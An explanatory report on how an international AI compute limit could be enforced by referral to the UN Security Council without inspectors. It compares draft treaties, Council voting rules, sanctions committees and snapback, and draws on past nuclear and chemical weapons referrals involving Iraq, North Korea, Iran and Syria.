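# Enforcing AI Compute Limits by Sanctions Referral When No One Inspects

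## What would it mean to enforce an AI compute limit by sanctions referral?

An AI compute limit is a rule that bans or licenses training runs above a stated size, or caps the hardware that a party may hold. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several draft treaties with such limits since 2023, but no government has signed one. They proposed them mostly out of fear that companies or governments will build systems nobody can control.

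Enforcing an AI compute limit by sanctions referral would mean formally reporting suspected or established non-compliance to a body that can impose penalties. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties rely on inspection by outsiders who have a right of access to the site. An AI treaty could enter into force years before anyone had set up an inspectorate, and that is the expected order of events in one well-known draft. Until inspectors exist, referral is the remaining means of enforcement. Under that draft, referrals would go to the United Nations Security Council, whose fifteen members can oblige all UN member states to apply sanctions such as asset freezes and trade bans. The Council usually manages each set of sanctions through a committee of the same fifteen states, which decides by consensus.

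The hard case is a state-backed actor, meaning a government programme or a company that a government funds, directs or protects. Domestic police and courts can deter a company acting alone, but not one with its government behind it, so anything that deters that company has to come from abroad.

### What a FLOP count measures

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. Proposals for limits use figures like 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

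*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example using the American firm Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (a processor specialised for training or running AI models). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At the same speed per chip, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in about twelve days, and ten thousand in just over a day.

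Compute limits cap the number of operations used in training because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, also found a practical reason throughout the proposals they reviewed. Compute is physical and has a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some hope of finding, counting and withholding it. Domestic law had already adopted compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Biden-era executive order required American developers to report runs above 10^26. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds.

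Compute is a rough proxy for capability. The scaling laws that link the two are observed regularities, and no deeper theory guarantees that they will hold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what had once taken about 8 × 10^25. Drafters therefore plan to revise their thresholds, once a year in some proposals and every couple of months in others. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to add later fine-tuning or the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A sanctions case is harder to build when the threshold changes and there is no agreed method of counting.

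The alternative is a capability restriction, a rule that bans AI systems able to do certain things, however much compute went into them. Such a rule targets the danger directly, and Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred it. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing the model after training is of limited help. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can change the results a lot, and that a model which passes a test of dangerous biology knowledge may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

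To refer a government for breaching a compute limit, the accuser has to show how many chips it used and for how long, then calculate the total. To show a breach of a capability restriction, the accuser needs access to the model itself and then has to persuade others of what the test results mean. A government that is hiding a project will not provide that access or debate the results.

### Declaring, detecting, judging, penalising

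People who talk about "enforcing" a compute limit often treat four separate jobs as one. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a ministry-funded company installs ten thousand H100s on an army base and starts a run of 10^25 FLOP. On the figures above, the run takes about twelve days.

The state should first have declared the hall and its chips in some register. If it did not, somebody has to detect the hall. Somebody then has to judge whether the chips exist, whether they trained a new model or only ran an old one for customers, whether the total compute passed the limit, and whether the state is answerable for what the company did. It makes sense to penalise someone only after those questions are settled.

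Independent monitoring is the standing collection of compliance data by a body that the monitored party does not control. Without it, a state can still declare its own hardware, but nobody else counts the chips. Detection then depends on whichever governments have good enough national technical means (their own satellites, intercepts and other intelligence tools) or on a lucky informant.

Judging violations becomes the weakest step without inspections, because no one has the job of establishing that the run took place and how big it was. The accuser presents evidence that is probably classified, the accused denies the charge, and the members of the Security Council can side with either for any reason.

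On paper, the Security Council can still penalise a violator without an inspectorate. Its legal powers do not depend on inspections, and it can vote for sanctions even on weak evidence. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, however good the evidence is.

### The Miotti–Wasil draft of 2023

The clearest model of a limit with referral and no inspectors is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. States must prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, including military ones, above 10^24 FLOP, which the draft calls the "Moratorium Threshold". Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may proceed if they can show that they follow the applicable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Scholefield and colleagues list the draft under 10^21 FLOP, which is the threshold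 for regulation, not for the ban. States must also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever the FLOP count.

Each state undertakes to report the amount and location of its own large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities", which the draft does not name. Each state also undertakes to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and report suspected violations to the Security Council.

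That last duty covers any "individual or group" suspected of developing or using "highly dangerous" AI systems. It does not mention governments, though a broad reading of "group" might include them. The duty is also not tied to the 10^24 figure, so a state that learned of a larger but apparently harmless run could argue that it had nothing to refer. A separate article commits the parties to report suspected non-compliance with the treaty but does not specify to whom. If the violator is a company protected by its own government, that government is the least willing to report it, even though it is the best placed to do so.

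The draft also never mentions sanctions, and it leaves what happens after the Council receives a report up to the Council. States promise "appropriate measures" of enforcement and agree to settle disputes over the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means.

Miotti and Wasil saw the gap, but their draft treaty leaves inspection to later negotiation and sets no deadline for it. Under the draft, self-reporting must work in a way that permits comprehensive verification and helps to expose secret facilities. The parties recognise the need for a protocol that lets independent evaluators investigate inside their borders, and they undertake to negotiate one in good faith. They make a similar promise about an international agency to verify compliance. The draft enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it and schedules the first review of the thresholds for one year later, but it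 gives no date for the evaluators or the agency. Two states could be bound by the ban for a decade with nobody checking either of them. A state that saw a referral coming could also leave on six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers train large models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, as in the H100 example above. Read literally, the limit would miss most of the runs it is meant to catch. A one-line change could fix this, but without it, a government could cite the definition in its defence before the Council.

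### A draft that starts from verification

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that argues for halting superintelligence development. Their 2025 draft has the same ban at 10^24 FLOP. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that mark by mid-2025, so the draft also caps further training of old models at 10^23 FLOP.

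Almost everything else differs, because the drafters assume that the parties will not believe each other. They reject voluntary submission of chips because China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and the United States would assume the same of China. Under their text, any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a declared facility. States have 120 days to find and register these clusters, must update the register at least every 90 days, and need approval before they move chips. A technical body coordinates the monitoring, with continuous verification on site. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may start only after American and Chinese inspectors in the building have approved them in writing.

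Under the most telling provision, the owner of a set of chips has to switch them off if the technical body decides that it cannot get enough assurance about what they are doing. Inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. A referral system without inspectors instead gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, because the accuser has to persuade the Council and an unproven case leads to no action.

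This draft does not make judging neutral. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspect site) and decides by consensus. Under that wording, each country seems able to block an inspection of itself. In return, each has its own inspectors at the other's large declared sites and explicit permission to keep gathering intelligence, so neither depends wholly on a vote to learn the facts.

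Sanctions come late in this scheme. Members first use export controls, national rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad, to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment away from countries outside the agreement. If that fails, or if someone turns out to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and may then escalate to other means of disrupting the project.

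A related treaty draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more explicit about those other means. *Article XII* permits "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence or imminently intends to. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. They are a last resort, to be used after other approaches such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, in no fixed order. But the draft waives this requirement in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which might well include a twelve-day training run. An appeal to the Council is therefore only one optional step before force in this draft, whereas a report to the Council is the only outside recourse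 that Miotti and Wasil name.

### Where governments stand

No binding treaty limits AI compute. Private researchers wrote the drafts above, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not exist. Earlier intergovernmental summits on AI in Britain, South Korea and France produced only non-binding pledges, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* noted in September 2025.

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the end of 2025, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security that took no position on governance. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributed the careful wording to disagreement among UN members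 over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

France then used its presidency of the Council to hold a ministerial meeting on 23 September 2026. It was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the Council had jurisdiction because AI spreads expertise of military use in cyber attack, biology and chemistry. A referral would need a similar argument, because the Council acts on threats to international peace and security, and a large computation in a data center is not obviously such a threat.

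The United States rejected this outright. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government was wholly against any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI in general.) He saw no reason to pause development and told other governments to legislate for their own people. This was settled policy, and he had said much the same in February, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

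China's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which sounds more open to international rules. In the same speech, The Free Press Journal (2026) reported, he attacked unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", said that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology, and urged them to promote open-source models. Promoting open-source models fits badly with a compute limit, since anyone can download such a model and train it further. In the reported remarks, he did not commit China to a limit on its own training runs.

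Britain and France were the most willing of the five permanent members to support international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that companies could not be left to prevent disaster on their own, and promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment with the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue between governments to rest on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. So at least two of the five states that can veto sanctions spoke in favour of keeping AI controls national, and one of them is home to many of the companies that a compute limit would bind first.

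The heads of two of those companies asked for more than their government would give, but for much less than a compute limit. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards, an incident notification system, and evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments.

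That request for verification is the closest either man came to discussing compute limits, and it concerns the detecting and judging steps, which a bare referral lacks. Neither list contains a FLOP ceiling or a penalty. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted frontier AI to be licensed and developers to be required to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. He did not name a compute threshold either. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* that the meeting ended with no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development.

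Developments since then have been between Washington and Beijing. Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this would not affect the two countries' competition to lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

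The Shenzhen understanding limits one use of AI, but not the size or capabilities of the models either country may train. It would be very hard to police from outside, because satellite images cannot show whether a human is in the chain of command. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the talks, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

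## How does a referral become a sanction?

A report to the Security Council puts a matter before its fifteen members for discussion. They must vote separately to impose sanctions, which customs officers and banks around the world then have to enforce. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two ideas of enforcement in the existing literature. One is that violations could lead to sanctions or be referred to the Security Council, as under other treaties. The other is that signatories could hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and switch it off themselves. Finke assumes that nobody will have such keys, which leaves enforcement to the Council.

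### Who may send a case to the Council

Article 35 of the United Nations Charter lets any member bring up any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction. A government that suspects a forbidden training run therefore doesn't need an AI treaty to raise it. A treaty can add a duty to report, a standard of evidence, or a body whose findings other governments take seriously.

The nuclear route has all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Under Article XII.C of its statute, they report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to a Board of 35 governments. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Article III.B.4 also requires the agency to notify the Council of any question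 within the Council's competence, without mentioning a formal finding. Each step in Article XII.C uses the word "shall", so in theory the process is automatic, as the Arms Control Association notes in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*.

In practice, the Board decides when to report non-compliance. It found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but delayed reporting it for more than a year to give Iran time to change course, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Russia and China voted against but could not block the decision, because the Board decides such questions by simple majority.

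Chemical weapons cases go through a conference of all the treaty's members. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference can suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures. In cases of "particular gravity", it must also bring the issue, with its information and conclusions, to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which makes it the closest precedent for a compute limit without an inspectorate. Under Article VI, quoted in a United Nations background paper (2004), any party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and should attach all possible evidence. Parties also agree to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Russia filed such a complaint in 2022 over alleged violations by Ukraine and the United States, and proposed an investigative commission, according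 to The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*.

The Miotti–Wasil draft requires less than this. In the version Miotti (2023) published as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a state can easily open a case because it need not attach evidence to its report. The accused developer's government can also easily ignore the case, since it has no duty to cooperate with a Council investigation.

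None of these routes legally binds the Council to act. An IAEA report is much more persuasive than a bare complaint because it has inspectors' measurements behind it, but the Council has no more legal duty to act on it.

### What the Council has to decide

Security Council members first have to agree to discuss the case. The Council treats this as a procedural decision, which under Article 27 of the UN Charter needs nine of fifteen votes and cannot be vetoed. When Russia and China objected to a meeting on Iran in March 2026, they lost the vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

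The Council may then investigate, under Article 34 of the Charter, whether a dispute or situation is likely to endanger peace. Article 34 is in Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, under which a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. An accused permanent member should therefore have no vote on whether to investigate it. The member could still argue that a suspicious data center is a "situation" and not a dispute, so it has no duty to abstain.

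Before the Security Council can impose sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, Article 39 requires it to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these and sets no standard of proof. It also doesn't equate breaking a treaty with threatening the peace, so the accuser has to show both that the training run happened and that it endangers other countries. A government that accepts the evidence of the run can still vote no because it thinks the model is harmless. The Council could also find a threat without deciding whether anyone broke the AI treaty.

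Before it decides on sanctions, the Council can call for provisional measures under Article 40. In an AI case, that might mean asking the accused state to switch off the chips while members consider the evidence. Under Article 41, the Council may impose sanctions by having members partly or completely interrupt trade, transport and communications with the accused, and break off diplomatic relations. Article 25 commits every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. The accused cannot avoid sanctions by calling its data centers an internal affair, because Article 2(7), which protects domestic matters from UN intervention, makes an exception for enforcement measures.

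A sanctions resolution needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States), but in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. A resolution condemning Iranian strikes passed in March 2026 with 13 votes while China and Russia abstained, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Even without a veto, a resolution fails if any seven of the 15 members withhold their support, because only eight votes remain.

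A permanent member accused of breaking a compute limit can veto sanctions against itself, because the duty to abstain in one's own dispute does not extend to Chapter VII. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. Under Article 12, it cannot make even those while the Security Council is dealing with the same dispute, unless the Council asks it to.

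### What a sanctions committee is for

The UN Security Council creates sanctions by resolution, setting out the measures and the criteria for applying them. It then usually sets up a committee to run them, using its power under Article 29 of the UN Charter to create subsidiary bodies. The committee does not hear the evidence and set the penalty as a court would. The most common measures are travel bans, asset freezes and arms embargoes, according to an overview by the United Nations (2023).

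The UN Security Council's page on its North Korea committee lists typical tasks. The committee names the people and companies that the sanctions apply to, decides on exemptions, examines reports from governments and experts, and reports to the Council every 90 days. It also acts on information about alleged violations of the sanctions, such as a banned shipment of coal, but it has no mandate to establish whether North Korea broke its nuclear commitments.

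The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), which govern the committee on Haiti, explain how a company gets onto a sanctions list. A government submits the name with a statement of its findings and evidence, which may include intelligence, court records or media reports. If no member objects within five working days, the committee adds the name. A member that wants more time can place a hold on the proposal for up to six months, and in extraordinary circumstances the committee can allow three more. After that the proposal goes through unless the member objects, which it can do with a short written note.

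The committee decides by consensus, so each of its fifteen members has a veto, as Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) explains. Under the Haiti guidelines, the chair can take a deadlocked question to the full Council, where nine votes would overcome an elected member's objection but not a permanent member's. The committee normally meets in private, so a government can protect a company without defending it publicly. Consensus also makes it hard for a company to get off the list, because any one member can block its removal.

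### Who watches and who enforces

The committee's members are diplomats, and they rely on a panel of experts for investigation. The Council sets up this small team to study how governments apply the sanctions and how smugglers and front companies evade them. The panel reports to the committee, and governments can cite its findings when they propose new names for the list.

A panel's mandate lapses unless the Council renews it, and a permanent member can veto the renewal. The Council created the North Korea panel in June 2009 and renewed it every year until Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024. The panel closed at the end of April, according to a fact sheet by Security Council Report. The sanctions stayed in force, and Japan, South Korea and the United States set up a monitoring team outside the UN. A panel also needs members, and in April 2026 China and Russia apparently rejected the candidates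 UN staff had proposed for the Iran panel.

A panel would not make up for the missing AI inspectorate. It starts work only after the Council has imposed sanctions, and it studies compliance with them. In an AI case it would mostly trace chip shipments and payments. It could presumably enter a data center only if the government invited it or the Council had ordered access.

Enforcement falls to national governments. The North Korea sanctions oblige all UN members to search cargo, freeze accounts, close joint ventures and turn ships away from their ports. Much of this depends on each government's judgement. Under a "catch-all" rule, for example, a state must block any item that it determines could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes, so a state that never makes that determination need not block anything under the rule. The Council caps crude oil deliveries at 4 million barrels a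 year, and the committee relies on supplying countries to report their own deliveries every 90 days.

An AI sanctions resolution could copy much of this, with AI chips in place of missile parts. It would need a new provision for rented computing, because a laboratory that trains its model on servers in another country imports nothing that a customs officer could stop.

### Snapback, or turning the veto around

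In one case the UN Security Council arranged its voting so that a veto would help the accuser. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and provided for ending the earlier UN sanctions. It also contained a procedure for bringing them back, which diplomats call snapback.

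Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decided otherwise or the complaining state reported that the two sides had resolved the issue.

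A veto normally blocks sanctions, but under snapback it blocked the continuation of sanctions relief. A permanent member that took part in the deal could therefore restore the sanctions by notifying the Council, vetoing the resolution to continue the relief, and waiting. It had to believe there had been a serious breach, but it did not have to prove it. This is a big attraction for an agreement without inspectors, because the accuser no longer has to persuade nine governments that its intelligence is good. The lack of a proof requirement is also the main objection to snapback, because a government could invoke it in bad faith or on poor evidence. If that government has a veto, the accused cannot stop the sanctions from returning, even if it is innocent.

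Snapback depended on sanctions that the Council had already agreed. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Each had to pass the ordinary way, without a veto. A failed vote can revive an old resolution that already specifies the banned goods and the people and companies to sanction, but it can't create a new embargo.

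The permanent members also had to give up their veto protection in advance. All fifteen Council members voted for the arrangement, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2015). It covered one country for about ten years, and under the resolution the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, but Russia and China still dispute that the three countries had the right to do so.

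The Council has no suspended AI sanctions to revive. It could try to create some by adopting sanctions against every party to an AI treaty and immediately suspending them. But the United States and China would have to vote for measures that each could later activate against the other with a single notification. It is hard to imagine either agreeing to that, though they might accept a version that applied only to other countries.

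The table compares the voting rules, assuming that all fifteen members take part.

| Decision | What it needs | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the case on the agenda | Nine votes | Any seven members |
| Impose sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | One permanent member, or any seven members |
| Renew a panel of experts | Nine votes and no veto | One permanent member, or any seven members |
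| Add a company to the list | Consensus in the committee | Any one member |
| Continue sanctions relief under snapback | Nine votes and no veto | One permanent member, or any seven members; the sanctions then return |

### One referral from start to finish

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and a ministry-funded laboratory in a mid-sized country trains a model with 3 × 10^24. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. With 2,000 H100 chips, each running at the speed in the earlier example, the laboratory's run passes the cap on the sixth day and ends on the eighteenth.

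A foreign intelligence service notices the chip purchases and the power use. The case can stop there if its government would rather protect a source or a trade deal. If the government writes to the Council instead, the case stops unless nine members are willing to discuss the letter.

The accused replies that the chips were only running an old model for customers, or that the training run was smaller than alleged. The accuser arrived at its figure of three times the limit by multiplying estimates, including the number of chips and their working speed. If it overestimated both by 75 percent, the true total is 0.98 × 10^24, which is legal. Without inspectors to settle the point, members can call the evidence inconclusive and take no action. If they vote to investigate instead, the accused can refuse to let anyone in.

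Even members who believe the accuser must still decide that there is a threat to the peace. Some will doubt this, given how many models above the cap are already in use. The sanctions vote comes next, and one veto or seven unwilling members would end the case.

Suppose the resolution passes. It bans the sale of AI chips to the country, sets criteria for freezing assets, and creates a committee and a one-year panel of experts. The accuser proposes adding the laboratory to the asset-freeze list. Another committee member places a hold, which could last nine months under rules like those for the Haiti sanctions, and then objects. The objection keeps the laboratory off the list, so it can still use its bank accounts. If the accused country holds an elected seat on the Council, it also sits on the committee and can make the objection itself. The chip ban still applies, but its effect depends on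 how well exporting countries enforce it. The panel closes after a year unless the Council renews it.

The model would almost certainly be finished long before any of this happened. The run takes less than three weeks, so even a 30-day snapback procedure like the one used for Iran, started on the first day, would end after the training did. Sanctions could still punish this run or hinder the next one.

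If the accused is a permanent member, the accuser can still send its letter and win the vote on the agenda. But the accused then vetoes the sanctions, which leaves embarrassment as the only penalty. Finke expects little more from such an agreement, since the great powers would have only minor material reasons to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations.

A government allied with a permanent member of the Security Council depends on how much that member will do to protect it. The member can veto the sanctions. It can also abstain in return for weaker ones, which makes it look reasonable, and later block listings in the sanctions committee, which meets in private. A government planning a forbidden training run cannot be sure which its ally will do.

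The Council can also sanction a private company without accusing its government of anything. The listing would give the company's aliases, subsidiaries, registration numbers and bank accounts so that banks can identify it. But a government that wants to stop the company can act faster itself. Miotti's text requires each state to develop and test emergency plans for this, including the ability to halt a run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. The Council matters mainly when the government refuses to use its plan, and the company's chances of avoiding sanctions then depend on whether that government or one of its allies has a veto.

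## What happened when earlier weapons violations were referred?

Most past referrals concerned nuclear weapons. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear arms accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts of their nuclear material. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, former IAEA inspections head Olli Heinonen reviewed the eight breaches that had reached the agency's Board. The Board reported Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council for action, and Romania and Libya for information only. It did not report Egypt or South Korea.

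Romania and Libya had admitted past breaches and were already correcting them. The Security Council punished neither country. It took no action on Romania in 1992 and issued a statement on Libya in 2004.

The table covers the four cases the Board referred for action and two cases about other weapons. It lists North Korea's 1993 and 2003 referrals separately.

| Case | Who found or alleged it | Time until referral | What the Council did | What the accused did next |
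|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors, after the Gulf War | Two months | Had already ordered disarmament | Stopped cooperating in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA inspectors | Ten months | Asked it to comply | Agreed to a freeze in 1994 |
| North Korea, 2003 | United States | Four months | No sanctions until 2006 | Tested a bomb |
| Iran, 2006 | Opposition group | Three and a half years | Sanctions after ten months | Reduced inspectors' access |
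| Syria (reactor), 2011 | Foreign informants | Three years | Nothing | Refused wider access |
| Syria (chemical weapons), 2017 | UN and OPCW investigators | Council already had the case | Russia and China vetoed sanctions | Faced a new accusation within weeks |
| US and Ukraine (biological weapons), 2022 | Russia | Weeks after talks failed | Rejected an investigation | Had nothing to answer |

### Iraq in 1991

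The Council did more about Iraq than about any other country here, and it acted without waiting for a referral. In April 1991, just after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had been under a trade embargo since the invasion of Kuwait. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, a study of how the IAEA reports violations, concludes that the Council seemingly relied on intelligence in judging that Iraq had sought nuclear material for weapons. The Council gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA's director general personally, hoping to bypass the agency's Board, where Iraq had a seat.

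The first inspections took place in May and June. On 18 July the Board found Iraq non-compliant by 31 votes to 1, with Iraq voting against, and reported this to the Council, which already knew. The inspectors had wider powers than ordinary safeguards allow and also had to help destroy the programme. They withdrew in December 1998 after Iraq stopped cooperating, returned in November 2002, and left again in March 2003 before the American invasion.

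Iraq had been under safeguards for years before the war, but routine inspections had missed its weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered it because Iraq lost the war and had to let them in. A government that suspects a forbidden training run will not usually have an army on the accused state's border, so Iraq is a poor guide to what a referral can do alone.

### North Korea's thirteen years without sanctions

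North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors arrived that May and took plutonium samples. Analysis showed that the plutonium had been in a reactor at times that did not fit North Korea's declaration, so the country had probably separated more than it admitted.

In February 1993 the Board held a closed session to look at American satellite images, the first time it had seen a government's intelligence. The images showed a trench running from a laboratory to an underground tank that might hold waste from undeclared work. North Korea's ambassador called them fake. North Korea refused a special inspection (one outside the routine schedule) of the suspect sites, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea non-compliant by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against, and reported it to the Council.

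This referral was about as well prepared as a referral can be. Within ten months of the first inspection, there were laboratory measurements, satellite images, an open refusal to let inspectors in, and a lopsided vote. Yet the Council took another five weeks to agree on a resolution, and because China objected to anything stronger, the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. According to Findlay, the General Assembly passed its own resolution that November by 140 votes to 1, but the Assembly could not impose anything.

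In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out the reactor's history. The Board reported North Korea again in June, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its main nuclear sites in return for fuel oil and the promise of new power reactors. After two referrals, North Korea had secured an aid package, but the freeze also let the IAEA monitor its main plutonium sites for eight years.

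The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it had left the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. The Council could not agree on a response, and six governments, including China and the United States, began separate talks that August.

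On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and created the committee that still runs them. The sanctions came thirteen and a half years after the first referral, and only after North Korea had built the weapon that the referrals were meant to prevent. This delay does not show whether the sanctions slowed the programme once they were in place.

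### The panel that Russia closed, and its replacement

The 1718 Committee's panel of eight experts produced two reports a year. Its last came on 7 March 2024, three weeks before Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The United States had drafted a one-year extension, and members had postponed the vote by six days for further talks, but they apparently could not agree on a new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

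Russia complained that the panel focused on trivial matters. But Bottollier-Depois (2024) points out in *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* that the veto came weeks after the panel had said it was looking into reported arms transfers between Russia and North Korea. The panel had begun to investigate a country that could end its mandate. Russia had allowed every round of North Korea sanctions between 2006 and 2017, so the drafters of those resolutions could not easily have foreseen that it would protect North Korea years later.

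The replacement is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), set up in October 2024 by the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary collective. Because it was not created by a Council resolution, a veto cannot end it, and it can accuse Russia openly.

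It did so in its first report, in May 2025. North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second report, that October, covered cybercrime. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* cites the report's estimate that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mostly in a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

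MSMT's third and latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, came out on 16 September 2026. The Council had ordered every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but the report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some build military drones in Russia. According to the report, the Russian government disguises workers as students by giving them student visas.

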